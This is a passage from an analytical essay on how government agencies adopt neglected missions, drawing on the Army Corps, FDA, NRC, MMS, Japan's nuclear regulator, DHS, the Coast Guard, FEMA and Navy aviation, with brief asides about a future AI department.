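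In the Water Resources Development Act of 2007, Congress ordered several reforms. It required independent experts to review certain studies and called for a separate safety review. The government had to revise its 1983 guidelines for planning water projects. The Corps also had to report every year on its progress in mitigation, which means making up for damage to wildlife and wetlands. But the same act authorised about 900 projects, studies and changes to earlier projects. The Congressional Research Service (2007) cites an estimate that these would cost $23 billion over 15 years.

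Three of the reforms took effect immediately. Almost two years later, members of Congress complained that the Corps had made little progress on them, according to Legal Planet's *Can You Teach an Old Corps New Tricks?*. A coalition led by AGC (2010), a contractors' association, also complained to a House committee that the Corps was carrying out the act slowly and with little openness.

The Corps did eventually set up the expert reviews. GAO's *Peer Review Process for Civil Works Project Studies Can Be Improved* (2012) counts 49 reviewed studies, at a direct cost of more than $9 million. The Corps included some studies that the act did not cover, and it accepted most of the experts' recommendations. These led to technical improvements but generally did not change which project the Corps chose. Corps officials told GAO that this was partly because the experts often reported after the Corps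 had settled on a design.

The Corps once had a tougher reviewer, a board of its own staff that examined thousands of proposed projects from 1902 to 1992 and recommended against more than half of them. The board's members were less independent than the experts who came later, but they judged the projects themselves. Congress abolished the board amid concern that it duplicated other internal reviews.

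Mitigation shows a similar gap between required procedure and actual work. A 1986 law required the Corps to make up for damage to wildlife before or during construction, and the reports that Congress ordered in 2007 showed whether it was doing so. In September 2024 GAO analysed the reports for 2009 to 2020 and found that in any given year only 49 to 64 percent of projects had kept mitigation level with construction or ahead of it. The reports made the failure visible, but it continued for more than a decade. By July 2024 the Corps had not sent Congress a report for any year after 2020, and officials said that other work had taken priority.

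The planning guidelines took even longer. The White House's environmental council took over the revision from the Corps and finished it. According to a letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats, every federal water agency except the Corps then adopted the new version. In 2020 Congress gave the Corps 180 days to do the same, but the Corps missed the deadline. Unlike the 1938 drug law, the 2020 mandate had no automatic consequence for missing the deadline, so the Corps could keep using the old guidelines.

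Some people inside the Corps wanted it to change. After Katrina, the Corps adopted a programme called Actions for Change, whose manager wrote that it would require a different culture. But in The Christian Science Monitor's *At U.S. Army Corps, shift of mission hasn't come easily*, critics argue that because legislators set aside money for projects they favoured, the Corps was more likely to suffer than to benefit from questioning one. A mandate to be more sceptical of projects was unlikely to overcome this incentive while the Corps's money still depended on building them.

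### Waiting for orders

Agencies can also change before they get a mandate. In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (2016), Boin, Kofman and colleagues asked whether early change helps an agency survive. Their study covered 1933 to 2011 and included 142 US federal agencies that the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory, had listed as independent for at least one year. Each agency provides its own entry every year, including a statement of its purposes. The researchers compared each entry with the previous year's and counted the purposes added or removed. They called one change minor and two or more major.

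They counted 153 major changes and 1,029 minor ones. The second figure probably counts individual additions and removals, because an agency's mission changed in only about 7 percent of the yearly observations. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission statement, while 13 changed it at least 20 times.

By the end of 2011, 74 of the 142 agencies no longer existed. The 74 include agencies that the government split up, merged or absorbed into others. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, counts as having ended in 1974, although successor agencies took over its work.

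Boin and colleagues report their results as hazard ratios. The hazard is the chance that a surviving agency will end in a given year, which averaged about 1.5 percent in their data. A hazard ratio divides that chance for agencies with some feature by the chance for agencies without it, after adjusting for other differences such as size. A ratio of 2 means twice the risk, and 0.5 means half. A ratio of 7.43 would raise a risk of 1.5 percent to about 11 percent.

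Overall, changing the mission statement had no clear effect on an agency's survival, but the timing of a change relative to legislation affecting the agency did seem to matter. One version of the analysis covered one year before and after the legislation, and another covered two years before and after.

| When the agency changed its mission | Hazard ratio, one-year version | Hazard ratio, two-year version |
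|---|---|---|
| Before the legislation | 7.43 | 4.06 |
| In the same year | 3.58 | 8.75 |
| After the legislation | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The estimates of 3.58 and 0.23 are only marginally significant by the usual standard. Boin and colleagues conclude that an agency does best to wait for a clear order before adapting. They suggest that changing early may draw political attention and make an agency look as if it has problems. Reorganising is also costly, so a sensible agency may do it only when it has to.

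The figures may have another explanation. An agency can react to a law only if it still exists after the law passes. One that changed its mission two years later had already come through a period of attention from Congress, which had presumably decided to keep it. Its low risk may reflect that decision more than the delay. Early changes have the opposite problem, because a change counts as early only if legislation follows it, and an agency in political trouble may both rewrite its mission and provoke Congress to act. Boin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure political support. They also don't say whether a law that abolishes an agency counts as legislation affecting it. If it does, some of the early changes came, by definition, just before the agency was abolished.

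The ratios also rest on few cases. The correlations in the article suggest that the ratio of 7.43 is based on about five agencies that ended, and the ratio of 0.12 on about one. The correlation between ending and having changed two years after a law is 0.00. The protective effect appears only when the model adjusts for changes at other times, which overlap considerably with the later ones. The results for an agency's origins are more dependable. Agencies with small budgets had about three times the risk of ending, and those that Congress created by statute lasted longer than those created by executive order.

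Boin and colleagues also accept that a mission statement may hide what an agency really does, and an agency can change its daily work for years before it updates its entry in a directory. An agency may also survive because it avoids difficult work, so its survival is weak evidence that it has taken on a new problem.

### Judging whether drugs work, before and after 1962

Boin and colleagues left out bureaus inside cabinet departments, so their study does not include the FDA. The FDA is a useful comparison because its officials may have changed their work before Congress told them to.

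*Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter's history of FDA's regulation of drugs, argues that the agency was judging whether drugs worked before Congress told it to in 1962. The usual account, repeated by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, is that FDA judged only safety until then. The 1938 law gave FDA the power to keep unsafe drugs off the market but left officials to work out what "safe" meant. According to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the book in Reason, they came to ask whether a drug's benefits outweighed its harms at a given dose, which required evidence of benefits. A drug that makes patients very ill may be acceptable if it cures a cancer but not if it relieves a headache. Reviewers could then ask whether a drug did better than a placebo or than the drugs already on sale.

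Critics objected at the time that judging whether a drug worked was a job for doctors and outside the agency's legal authority. Their objection supports Carpenter's account, since they were unlikely to protest against something officials weren't doing. But it does not show how often or how consistently reviewers rejected drugs for lack of benefit.

FDA also helped bring about its own mandate. It had helped draft a reform bill, which was making little progress in Congress. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had declined to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The United States largely avoided that harm. To revive the bill, Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee staff leaked Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*, which published it in July 1962. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and Congress passed the amendments by October.

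The statute confirmed some of what the agency already did, but it also settled the argument over the agency's authority and ended the automatic approval of drugs when reviewers ran out of time. It required FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked. Reviewers who had been stretching the word "safe" could now openly reject a drug for lack of good evidence that it worked.

In the 1990s, Commissioner David Kessler tried to regulate cigarettes as a drug without new legislation to back the agency. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the agency that power. Officials can evidently go somewhat beyond the accepted reading of a statute, but they are vulnerable to legal challenge until the legislature supports them.

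The statute also left officials a lot to decide. Carpenter argues that how FDA used its powers mattered more than the text of the laws. The agency decided what counted as a convincing trial, and companies designed their research accordingly. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the book's scholarship but finds it less helpful on what motivates regulators. The reservation is fair, because officials who want a strong reputation and officials who simply want drugs to work may behave in much the same way.

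The FDA case also suggests a problem with the advice to wait for orders. If FDA had been in the sample and had updated its entry after 1962, Boin and colleagues would have counted it as an agency that waited. But according to Carpenter, FDA had already been changing its practice for years and had helped write the 1962 law.

Several differences between the agencies help explain why the Corps's mandate stalled and FDA's took hold. FDA's new standard applied to a decision that its reviewers were already making, and many of them wanted the power. The Corps had to add a step to a process that already ended in a decision to build, and Congress continued to reward building. Two cases can't show which difference mattered most, but the FDA case suggests that a mandate is easier to carry out when some staff have already begun the work.

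### Making an agency attend to a neglected goal

Biber considers several ways a legislature can respond when an agency neglects part of its mandate. The legislature can make the decision itself, for instance by choosing which forests to protect. This works for a few important choices, but legislators delegate decisions because they lack the time to make them. The legislature can also order the agency to develop better information about the neglected goal. But the agency may resist the order for the same reasons it neglected the goal, and the Corps's missing reports show how that can happen.

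A legislature can also have a second agency that cares about the neglected goal comment on the first agency's plans. Biber, following the legal scholars DeShazo and Freeman, calls this the "agency as lobbyist" model. It takes few resources and may reveal new facts, but the first agency can ignore the comments. Since 1944 the Interior Department and the governors of affected states have been able to comment on proposed Corps projects, but this did not prevent the faulty studies that led to the 2007 reforms.

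In the "agency as regulator" model, the second agency can block the first. For example, the White House budget office reviews other agencies' regulations for economic efficiency, and the President enforces its decisions. The Fish and Wildlife Service has this kind of power over projects that threaten endangered species, and private citizens can sue to enforce the law. Biber thinks this model is more likely to secure at least minimum compliance, but enforcement is more burdensome because White House review takes up the time of the President's staff and citizen enforcement leads to litigation.

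Another advantage of a blocking agency is that the first agency does not have to change its mission. Its engineers can still want to build dams, as long as the blocking agency can stop a dam that would wipe out a fish species. The disadvantage is that the engineers may do only what it takes to pass the check. They will also know the project better than the people checking it, so a problem that the law doesn't cover and the blocking agency doesn't think to ask about may go unnoticed.

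Giving each goal to a separate agency would provide it with staff who wanted to pursue it, but would make coordination harder. Ranking the goals within one agency avoids that problem but can lead staff to neglect the lower-ranked ones, according to *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*. Biber adds that a full split is often impractical because the goals concern the same thing. If Congress gave a forest's timber to one agency and its owls to another, the first agency would still manage the trees the owls live in.

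## New agencies and internal reform

A legislature that doesn't trust an existing agency with a new problem can create a new agency. The usual argument for doing so is that an existing agency's staff, its routines, and the people and companies it deals with keep its mission from changing, and that a new agency starts without them. If this is true, a problem that no existing mission covers needs a new agency.

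### The theory of replacement

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave this argument its strongest theoretical form in 1977, when most of their colleagues were studying how organisations adapt. According to AcaWiki's *The population ecology of organizations*, they argued that organisations are largely inert, or that theorists can at least treat them that way. An organisation has money tied up in equipment and trained staff, its managers see only part of what goes on around them, and any reorganisation threatens somebody's share of the budget. On this view, few organisations adapt when conditions change. Instead, those that suited the old conditions die out and new ones take their place.

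In 1984 Hannan and Freeman added a reason why inertia should persist. Customers and funders favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions, and both qualities depend on stable routines. An organisation that changes its mission or another central feature loses part of that advantage, and for a while it is as likely to fail as a new one.

The theory describes organisations that compete for money and customers. Agencies seldom compete this way, because a legislature usually gives each job to one of them. Closing an agency also doesn't necessarily remove its people. Some of the agencies that Boin and colleagues counted as ended were split or merged, and in such cases much of the staff carries on in the successor agencies. Most of what made an agency inert can therefore survive its formal closure.

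Whether the second premise is true depends on how new the agency is. Structural separation moves a function, and normally its staff, from one agency to another, so that the two purposes no longer share leaders and budgets. A merger puts several agencies under one head. More rarely, a government creates an agency and hires most of its staff rather than transferring them, as the United States did in 2002 when the new Transportation Security Administration recruited tens of thousands of airport screeners. A proposed AI department could be any of these, depending on where its staff came from.

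### Regulators with conflicting duties

The first premise has the most support where an agency has to both help and restrain the same people. The US Immigration and Naturalization Service, for example, had to find and remove illegal immigrants but also ease the entry of foreign farm workers. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) cites research that linked this conflict to low staff morale.

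Christopher Carrigan tested the point more widely in a forerunner of *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*. Under President George W. Bush, White House budget examiners scored almost every federal programme, partly on whether it achieved its goals. Regulators that also ran non-regulatory programmes, such as the Internal Revenue Service, scored worse on average than both agencies that mainly regulate and agencies that do little regulating, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The problem therefore probably comes from combining the two kinds of work, rather than from either one alone.

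However, the scores are examiners' judgments, and Congress may combine duties where the job was already difficult. The scores also can't show whether splitting an agency would have improved its performance rating. Agencies that governments did split provide better evidence on that question.

### The Atomic Energy Commission, 1974–75

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and from 1954 it expected the Commission both to promote civilian nuclear power and to keep it safe. In 1961 the Commission put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but the same commissioners still oversaw both promotion and safety. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and moved its weapons work and reactor research to a new energy research agency. Licensing and inspection went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975 and took over the old regulatory staff,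 their rules and their pending cases.

At first, the reorganisation changed the structure of nuclear regulation more than its practice. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny. It concluded that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced how the NRC regulated. It also found that the NRC was preoccupied with licensing plants and paid too much attention to equipment and too little to the people operating it.

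Kemeny's commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter kept the commissioners and strengthened their chairman. The NRC then stationed inspectors at every plant, tightened its requirements for training operators, and set up an office to look for patterns in minor failures. When the Tennessee Valley Authority shut down its reactors in 1985 over safety problems, the NRC would not let them restart until the Authority had dealt with the problems. Separation may have made such decisions easier, since the NRC had no reactor programme to protect. But the NRC was already separate before the accident, and its clearest changes came afterwards.

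### The Minerals Management Service, 2010–11

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased offshore areas to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* rig started a spill of about 4.9 million barrels into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar decided to split the agency, explaining that it had "three distinct and conflicting missions" (The Regulatory Review, *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, 2011).

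Interior moved revenue collection to a new office in October 2010. A year later, it moved leasing to one new bureau and safety enforcement to another. Most of the staff came from MMS, although the government also hired more inspectors and engineers. Interior adopted stricter rules on well design and on how companies manage safety, but it issued the first of these in 2010, before the safety bureau existed. In 2016, Congress's auditors found that the safety bureau had made limited progress improving its investigations and still relied on procedures from before the spill.

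Many people blamed the old agency for the disaster. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010), for example, criticised it for failing to restrain BP, the company drilling the well. Carrigan doubts that combining revenue collection with regulation was the cause. The two staffs worked under different associate directors, and only a few senior officials dealt with both. The revenue staff worked mainly from Colorado, far from the Gulf. Before the spill, reformers had wanted the two groups to work together more closely, because they blamed the distance between them for MMS's poor revenue collection.

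Critics also said that MMS depended on fees from the companies it regulated. But Carrigan and Poole point out that the fees came from leases that were not yet producing oil or gas, so the agency would have collected more by refusing permission to produce.

The Interior Department created MMS in 1982 to merge functions that the Geological Survey and the Bureau of Land Management had shared. Their failure to coordinate had cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The department later split the merged functions to fix a different failure.

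Carrigan's argument works well against the idea that revenue collection corrupted safety regulation, but it is less convincing about leasing and development. The officials who managed offshore production worked under the same associate director as those who regulated it, without the internal barrier that kept the revenue staff apart. MMS also faced outside pressure. The blog post *Why Agencies Fail* argues that when MMS sped up the permits for BP's well, it was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected. Those members and the oil companies were still there after the split, which is a problem for the second premise even if every employee is new.

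### Japan's nuclear regulator, 2012

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, the Japanese parliament abolished the agency. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission attached to the environment ministry, took over in September 2012. Again, most of the staff came from the old regulator, but the new law tried to change their incentives by barring them, in principle, from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power.

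Practice changed more clearly in Japan than in the two American cases. In 2013 the Authority issued stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and severe accidents, and applied them to existing reactors as well as new ones. No Japanese reactor ran between September 2013 and August 2015. In November 2024 the Authority, whose predecessor belonged to a pro-nuclear ministry, refused to let the second reactor at the Tsuruga plant restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first outright refusal under the new standards, and it was costly for the plant's owner.

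It is hard to say how much of this was due to separation, because the accident, the law, the standards, the new leaders and the career rule all arrived within about two years. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan 2017), which covers Fukushima, the Gulf spill and the financial crisis, disputes the common view that regulators failed because of conflicting duties. Still, old staff clearly did not prevent a change in Japan, since many of the same people enforced stricter rules with different standards and career prospects.

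### The Department of Homeland Security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States carried out its largest government reorganisation in half a century, mostly by merging existing agencies. President Bush had at first opposed a new department, relying instead on a White House office under Tom Ridge, who met him at least three times a day. According to a paper from the Wilson Center, officials said this access gave Ridge all the authority he needed and kept 535 members of Congress from running the war on terrorism. In 2002 Bush changed his mind and proposed a department much larger than other reformers had suggested.

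In *Crisis Bureaucracy*, Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) give two explanations for why President Bush came to support creating the Department of Homeland Security. Congress seemed likely to create it anyway, and he did not want to lose. More important, in their view, the merger served domestic aims that had little to do with terrorism. The department took in 22 agencies, including the disaster agency FEMA and a laboratory for animal diseases. Many of them received new security duties, but the President had promised that the merger would not cost more. The agencies therefore had to take resources from their older duties, such as environmental regulation, which his administration was less keen on.

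Cohen and colleagues infer this aim partly from choices that otherwise make little sense. The administration pressed for the largest possible department even though some of its own aides warned that the merger carried security risks. It was also willing to consider including the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration. Cohen and colleagues admit that they can't establish how far the President and his advisers consciously planned to weaken the older duties. Some of the evidence has more ordinary explanations. A promise not to spend more makes any reorganisation easier to sell, and moving whole agencies is simpler than dividing them.

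However, the mechanism doesn't depend on anyone's intentions and can work without a merger. *Running Aground* (Cuéllar 2007) describes how members of Congress pressed the federal firearms bureau to take on more criminal investigations without giving it matching resources. The share of licensed gun dealers the bureau inspected fell from 54.7 percent in 1969 to 4.8 percent in 1998.

A merger can also strengthen an older duty. In the late 1930s President Roosevelt moved the Public Health Service out of the Treasury, where health was a low priority, into the new Federal Security Agency. Cuéllar (2009), in *‘Securing’ the Nation*, finds that Roosevelt's and later administrations used the vagueness of the word "security" to build support for social programmes and regulation. After 2001, the Bush administration defined homeland security mostly as counterterrorism, which made it harder for agencies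 to defend their older work as security.

### Measuring the Coast Guard's shift

The Coast Guard, the largest agency in the new department, moved there from the Transportation Department in March 2003. It guards ports, rescues sailors, enforces fishing laws and responds to oil spills. Because it records how many hours its ships, boats and aircraft spend on each programme, its work before and after the merger is unusually easy to compare.

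According to GAO's *Coast Guard Programs* (2004), the Coast Guard's total hours rose from about 534,000 per year before the September 11 attacks to about 741,000 in fiscal year 2003. Port security rose from 19,000 hours, less than 4 percent of the total, to almost 255,000, or 34 percent. Hours spent on search and rescue fell by 22 percent, on domestic fisheries by 26 percent, and on catching drug smugglers by 44 percent.

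Edward Stulginsky's *Statement* to a House subcommittee (2006), given for the department's Inspector General, lets readers check the timing. The US fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2002 ended two months before the President signed the law creating the department.

| Fiscal year | Homeland security's share of hours |
|---|---|
| Two-year average before the attacks | 38% |
| 2001 | 41% |
| 2002 | 58% |
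| 2003 (merger in March) | 62% |
| 2004 | 63% |
| 2005 | 61% |

By 2005 the share had risen 23 percentage points, and 20 of those points came before the merger. The attacks and the port duties that followed changed the Coast Guard's work while it was still in its old department. The merger may have helped keep the share high after the emergency passed, but the figures can't show what would have happened without it.

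Hours spent on the Coast Guard's older missions fell less sharply than their share of the total. Applying these percentages to GAO's totals gives roughly 331,000 hours for those missions before the attacks and 282,000 in fiscal 2003, a fall of about 15 percent. By 2005 the hours were back to within 3 percent of the earlier level, according to Stulginsky. The Coast Guard had more boats, so it could do nearly as much of its older work as before, even though that work was now a minority of what it did. Hurricane Katrina also added to the hours, because the Coast Guard sent more than a third of its aircraft to the Gulf Coast in the last months of the period.

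The table understates the Coast Guard's turn towards counterterrorism because the law that created the department counts drug and migrant patrols, which the Coast Guard had long carried out, as homeland security. When a ship moved from chasing smugglers to guarding a harbour, the homeland security share stayed the same.

Ship and aircraft hours leave out most work that people do on foot or at a desk. GAO said it excluded marine safety and pollution because the Coast Guard mostly handles them without ships or aircraft. Cuéllar doubts this, since inspectors have to travel to vessels. He cites Coast Guard figures, released by a senator's office, showing that hours fell by 43 percent for marine safety and 64 percent for environmental protection. If GAO is right, those declines affected only a small part of the work. Cuéllar's stronger evidence is that spending on environmental protection fell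 from over $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005.

He also counts new safety and environmental rules. The Coast Guard issued about 3.8 a year in President Clinton's last six years, 2.6 a year under Bush before the merger, and 2 a year afterwards. The numbers are small, but much of this decline also seems to have come before the merger, and the change of president could explain part of it.

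Results did not always get worse when the Coast Guard spent fewer hours on a mission. The share of sailors in distress whom it saved rose from 84.2 percent in 2001 to 87.7 percent in 2003, even though search and rescue hours fell. Officials told GAO that there had been fewer distress calls and that boats on security patrol were sometimes closer to the accident.

For port security, by contrast, the Coast Guard had no measure of success until 2005, although port security had taken up more hours than any other mission for about three years. The agency's mission had changed dramatically if judged by hours, but only partly if judged by what it counts as failure, because nobody had worked out what failing at port security would look like short of another attack.

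Congress had anticipated some of this. A House committee voted to keep the Coast Guard out of the department. The committee lost, but the final law barred the Secretary from significantly reducing the Coast Guard's missions without further legislation, except for up to 90 days in an emergency. The law also required the yearly audits from which Stulginsky's figures come. These protections, along with the new boats, may partly explain why the older work recovered.

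### When reform inside an agency works

Changing an existing agency is easier if its staff don't identify strongly with one kind of work. Carrigan and Poole describe research by Sharon Gilad on two financial regulators, Britain's Financial Services Authority and the supervision department of the Bank of Israel. Both were responsible for keeping banks solvent and protecting bank customers, and in the years before the 2008 financial crisis both came under public pressure to do more for customers. The Israeli department resisted because it saw itself as a guardian of solvency, but the British authority took up the new work enthusiastically because it wanted to be a world leader in all kinds of regulation.

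In this respect internal reform succeeded in Britain without a new agency. But the Authority neglected the solvency of banks, and Britain was more exposed than Israel when the crisis came. An agency that easily takes on a new purpose may also easily abandon an old one.

Internal reform also makes sense when two functions need the same information. In 2010 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that supervising banks made the Fed a better central bank, and vice versa. He had an interest in keeping those supervisory powers, and critics replied that several large banks had failed under the Fed's supervision. The argument is stronger for offshore oil, where the government had already tried dividing the work and lost revenue.

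If the functions stay together, managers can still partly separate them by giving each its own chain of command or office, or by staffing them from different professions. This lets employees concentrate on one purpose, but it loses some of the shared information that was the reason for keeping the functions together. The staffs may also come to resent each other. In the US State Department, a reorganisation led to friction partly because different groups of employees had different appraisal systems.

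A new agency has these problems too, and it may also duplicate another agency's work or fight with it over who is in charge. Expertise may be the hardest thing to replace. In 1975 few Americans outside the Atomic Energy Commission and the industry knew how to license a reactor, and Japan had much the same problem in 2012. Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority needed more specialists, so in March 2014, about a year and a half after it opened, it absorbed the old regulator's technical support organisation.

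## Leadership and career paths

Histories of successful new or reformed agencies usually give much of the credit to the person who ran them. Leadership covers several kinds of work, and some have much longer-lasting effects than others.

### Announcements, allies and promotions

A new leader's easiest step is to announce a priority in a speech, mission statement or memo. Staff then know what the leader wants, but the next leader can announce a different priority.

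Winning political support is harder. A leader who persuades legislators or the head of government can get money, fend off rival agencies and stop hostile bills. But these allies often trust the leader personally, so their support can end when either the leader or the allies leave office.

A leader can also create a promotion pathway, a career route by which staff who specialise in the new work can reach senior posts. Building one is slow, but it is the change most likely to outlast the leader. People who rise through the new work later decide whom to promote, and they tend to value the skills that got them promoted. Their success also draws ambitious recruits into the work. A successor who wants to restore the old priorities then has to overrule or replace many senior staff.

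Old missions survive because the people who choose new leaders built their own careers on the old work. The US Army twice passed over H. R. McMaster for promotion to general, although he was a successful officer and had written a well-known book on the military's part in the failures of the Vietnam War. According to CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation, contemporary accounts suggest that he was promoted in 2008 only because the Army brought General David Petraeus home from Iraq to chair the promotion board. Officers like him have a career path only if later boards, under other chairmen, keep promoting them.

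### Rosen's theory of peacetime innovation

Armed forces are a good place to study promotion because they fill almost all their senior posts from within. In *Winning the Next War*, the political scientist Stephen Rosen (1994) argues that they can innovate rather than always preparing for the last war. He treats peacetime and wartime innovation separately because the obstacles are different. In peacetime, a new idea can't be tested against an enemy, so much depends on who supports it.

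According to Rosen, peacetime innovation begins when respected senior officers see a lasting change in the kind of war their service may have to fight. They develop a new "theory of victory", an explanation of how the service would win such a war, and turn it into critical tasks that officers can learn and practise. They then create a promotion pathway for the junior officers who take up those tasks.

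The last step matters because a young officer takes a risk by learning an unproven way of fighting. Rosen warned in a 1988 essay that without a new path to senior rank, such an officer may end up in a "dead-end speciality" (quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"*, 2014). The best junior officers would then avoid the new work, and the senior officers who believed in it would retire without successors.

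### Aircraft carriers in the US Navy

After the First World War, the US Navy centered on battleships, and battleship officers dominated its senior ranks. In 1921 the Navy set up a Bureau of Aeronautics under Rear Admiral William Moffett and gave it control over the design and construction of naval aircraft. Aviators at first objected to Moffett because he was a battleship officer, but they later found that they needed his standing and political skill.

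Jelonek, an Air Force colonel who studied the Navy's adoption of aviation for lessons about space forces, lists five policies he considers indispensable to it. One was to demonstrate that aircraft made the battleship more effective, and Moffett's allies did not ask battleship officers to accept that their ships were obsolete. Another was to create a career path that let aviators reach senior rank.

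According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*, a senior officer had to be a pilot to command a carrier. Congress put a version of this rule into law in 1926, though the law also accepted officers trained as aerial observers. Few aviators were senior enough to command a large ship at the time, so some older officers learned to fly in mid-career. Most aviators also continued to serve on ordinary ships, which kept them in touch with the rest of the Navy. The Navy still had more pilots than senior posts to offer them.

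By the U.S. Naval Institute's count, the change took about 24 years, from 1919, when the Navy's General Board first considered naval aviation, to 1943, when the Pacific Fleet received new tactical instructions. Moffett died in an airship crash in 1933, but the Navy kept training and promoting aviators. An agency that relied only on internal promotion to get misalignment specialists into its top posts might have to wait about as long.

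War was also a major reason carriers displaced battleships. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* argues that institutional learning determines whether a navy makes use of a new technology, and that wartime competition speeds up that learning and tests it. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 put much of the American battleship fleet out of action, leaving the Navy to rely on its carriers. The promotion pathway explains why the Navy had experienced aviators by then, but it doesn't explain as well why carriers displaced battleships so quickly afterwards.

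### Pressure from civilians

Barry Posen, another political scientist, gives civilians a much larger role. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, as Small Wars Journal summarises it, he argues that military innovation comes from the top down, driven mostly by civilian leaders. Services left to themselves prefer what they already know how to do. When a foreign threat grows, civilian leaders have a reason to examine military plans and insist on changes.

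Posen's best-known example is Britain in the late 1930s, when ministers pressed an air force that favoured bombers to invest more in fighters. Those fighters defended the country in 1940. Rosen replies that air force officers had been developing air defence for years before the ministers intervened.

The journal describes Rosen's theory as "bottom-up", which is a little misleading because admirals and generals start the process in his account. The two writers differ mainly over whether the pressure has to come from outside the service. The carrier case fits neither theory perfectly, because Congress protected the aviators' careers by law, but naval officers worked out what carriers were for. Civilians can probably force a single large decision, such as buying more fighters, more easily than they can control hundreds of promotions a year.

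In the United States, the president chooses the top officials of civilian agencies and can bring in outsiders. A career path inside a civilian agency, unlike one in the armed forces, therefore usually stops below the most powerful posts.

### FEMA under James Lee Witt

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is a good test of how long a leader's changes last, because it had three very different directors in 25 years. President Carter created it in 1979 by combining more than 100 programmes, some for natural disasters and some for nuclear war. *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (Patrick Roberts, 2004) is a history of the agency based on archives and on interviews with 23 current and former senior employees and other emergency managers.

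In the early 1980s, FEMA's director, Louis Giuffrida, wanted it to be a national security agency. FEMA drew up a secret plan for martial law that would have given it control of the country in a national crisis. The Attorney General objected that FEMA was exceeding its proper role, and Giuffrida resigned in 1985 after coming under investigation for fraud. He had a clear priority, but FEMA lacked the money, expertise and allies to act on it.

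National security work still took up much of FEMA when Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992. The national security division controlled FEMA's satellite phones, so the hurricane team bought walkie-talkies from Radio Shack. A review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that national security took up about 38 percent of FEMA's staff and 27 percent of its budget, not counting disaster relief. The Academy raised the possibility of abolishing FEMA but recommended moving its resources to an "all hazards" approach, which favours equipment and plans that work in any kind of disaster.

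James Lee Witt, a former county judge and emergency services director from Arkansas, became director of FEMA in 1993 and made "all hazards" its stated mission. In practice this meant mostly natural disasters, since they were by far the most common hazards.

Witt also worked hard to win over Congress. In his first months he spoke to the chairs of the 20 committees with a stake in the reorganisation. He asked a congressman who had introduced a bill to abolish FEMA to give him a year. During the Midwestern floods of 1993 he called every member of Congress from the nine affected states. In 1994 Congress repealed the 1950 civil defence law, and about $196 million in FEMA's budget moved from defence-related work to natural disasters and all-hazards programmes.

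Witt then closed the national security directorate, leaving a small office in its place. FEMA reassigned more than 100 defence and security staff and withdrew the security clearances of nearly 40 percent of the employees who held them. Witt abolished ten posts that presidents had used to reward supporters and chose deputies with disaster experience. FEMA began sending supplies before a storm arrived instead of waiting for a state to list what it needed. A new directorate worked on mitigation, and a programme called Project Impact helped communities reduce their risks before disasters struck.

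The agency was also willing to give up work from its old purpose. It declined a chance to train local emergency crews for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, and the Defense and Justice Departments ran the training instead. A former civil defence official told Roberts he had asked Witt twice and Witt had refused. Witt said he had tried to bring the Justice Department's programme into FEMA, but the Attorney General had refused. Either way, terrorism was a low priority at FEMA, and in the late 1990s a national commission on security found the agency unprepared to lead a defence against it.

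### FEMA after Witt

The next director, Joe Allbaugh, had managed George W. Bush's election campaign. In May 2001, four months before the September 11 attacks, he brought back an office for national preparedness, mainly to train emergency crews for terrorism. He also cancelled Project Impact. An earthquake then struck near Seattle, one of the programme's model cities, and the city's mayor credited Project Impact with limiting the damage. Roberts reports that Congress restored the money that year.

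*Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (Birkland 2009) nevertheless dates FEMA's decline from before the attacks. Congress cut mitigation funding, made local governments compete for it, and required them to pay a larger share of the costs. Allbaugh also scolded Davenport, Iowa, for not building a floodwall, although the city had chosen to clear buildings from the floodplain instead, as FEMA had encouraged communities to do under Witt.

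At first the all-hazards mission seemed to survive September 11. In 2003 the administration promised a "new paradigm" in a 53-page draft of a national response plan, which treated natural disasters as one of five kinds of emergency. State and local officials objected, and an 11-page version returned to the all-hazards approach. In 2004 Roberts took this as evidence that a strong reputation can protect an agency's mission, though he warned that it would take several years to be sure.

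By then FEMA had already lost much of what Witt had built. In March 2003 it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, and its director no longer reported to the President. The department moved disaster preparedness grants to a separate office. After Hurricane Katrina, Roberts wrote in an article for the Hoover Institution that departures, early retirements and low morale had weakened the career staff by 2003. Appointees with little disaster experience replaced Witt's team. One was the director, Michael Brown, whom Roberts had called "well regarded" in 2004 and who had previously worked for the International Arabian Horse Association.

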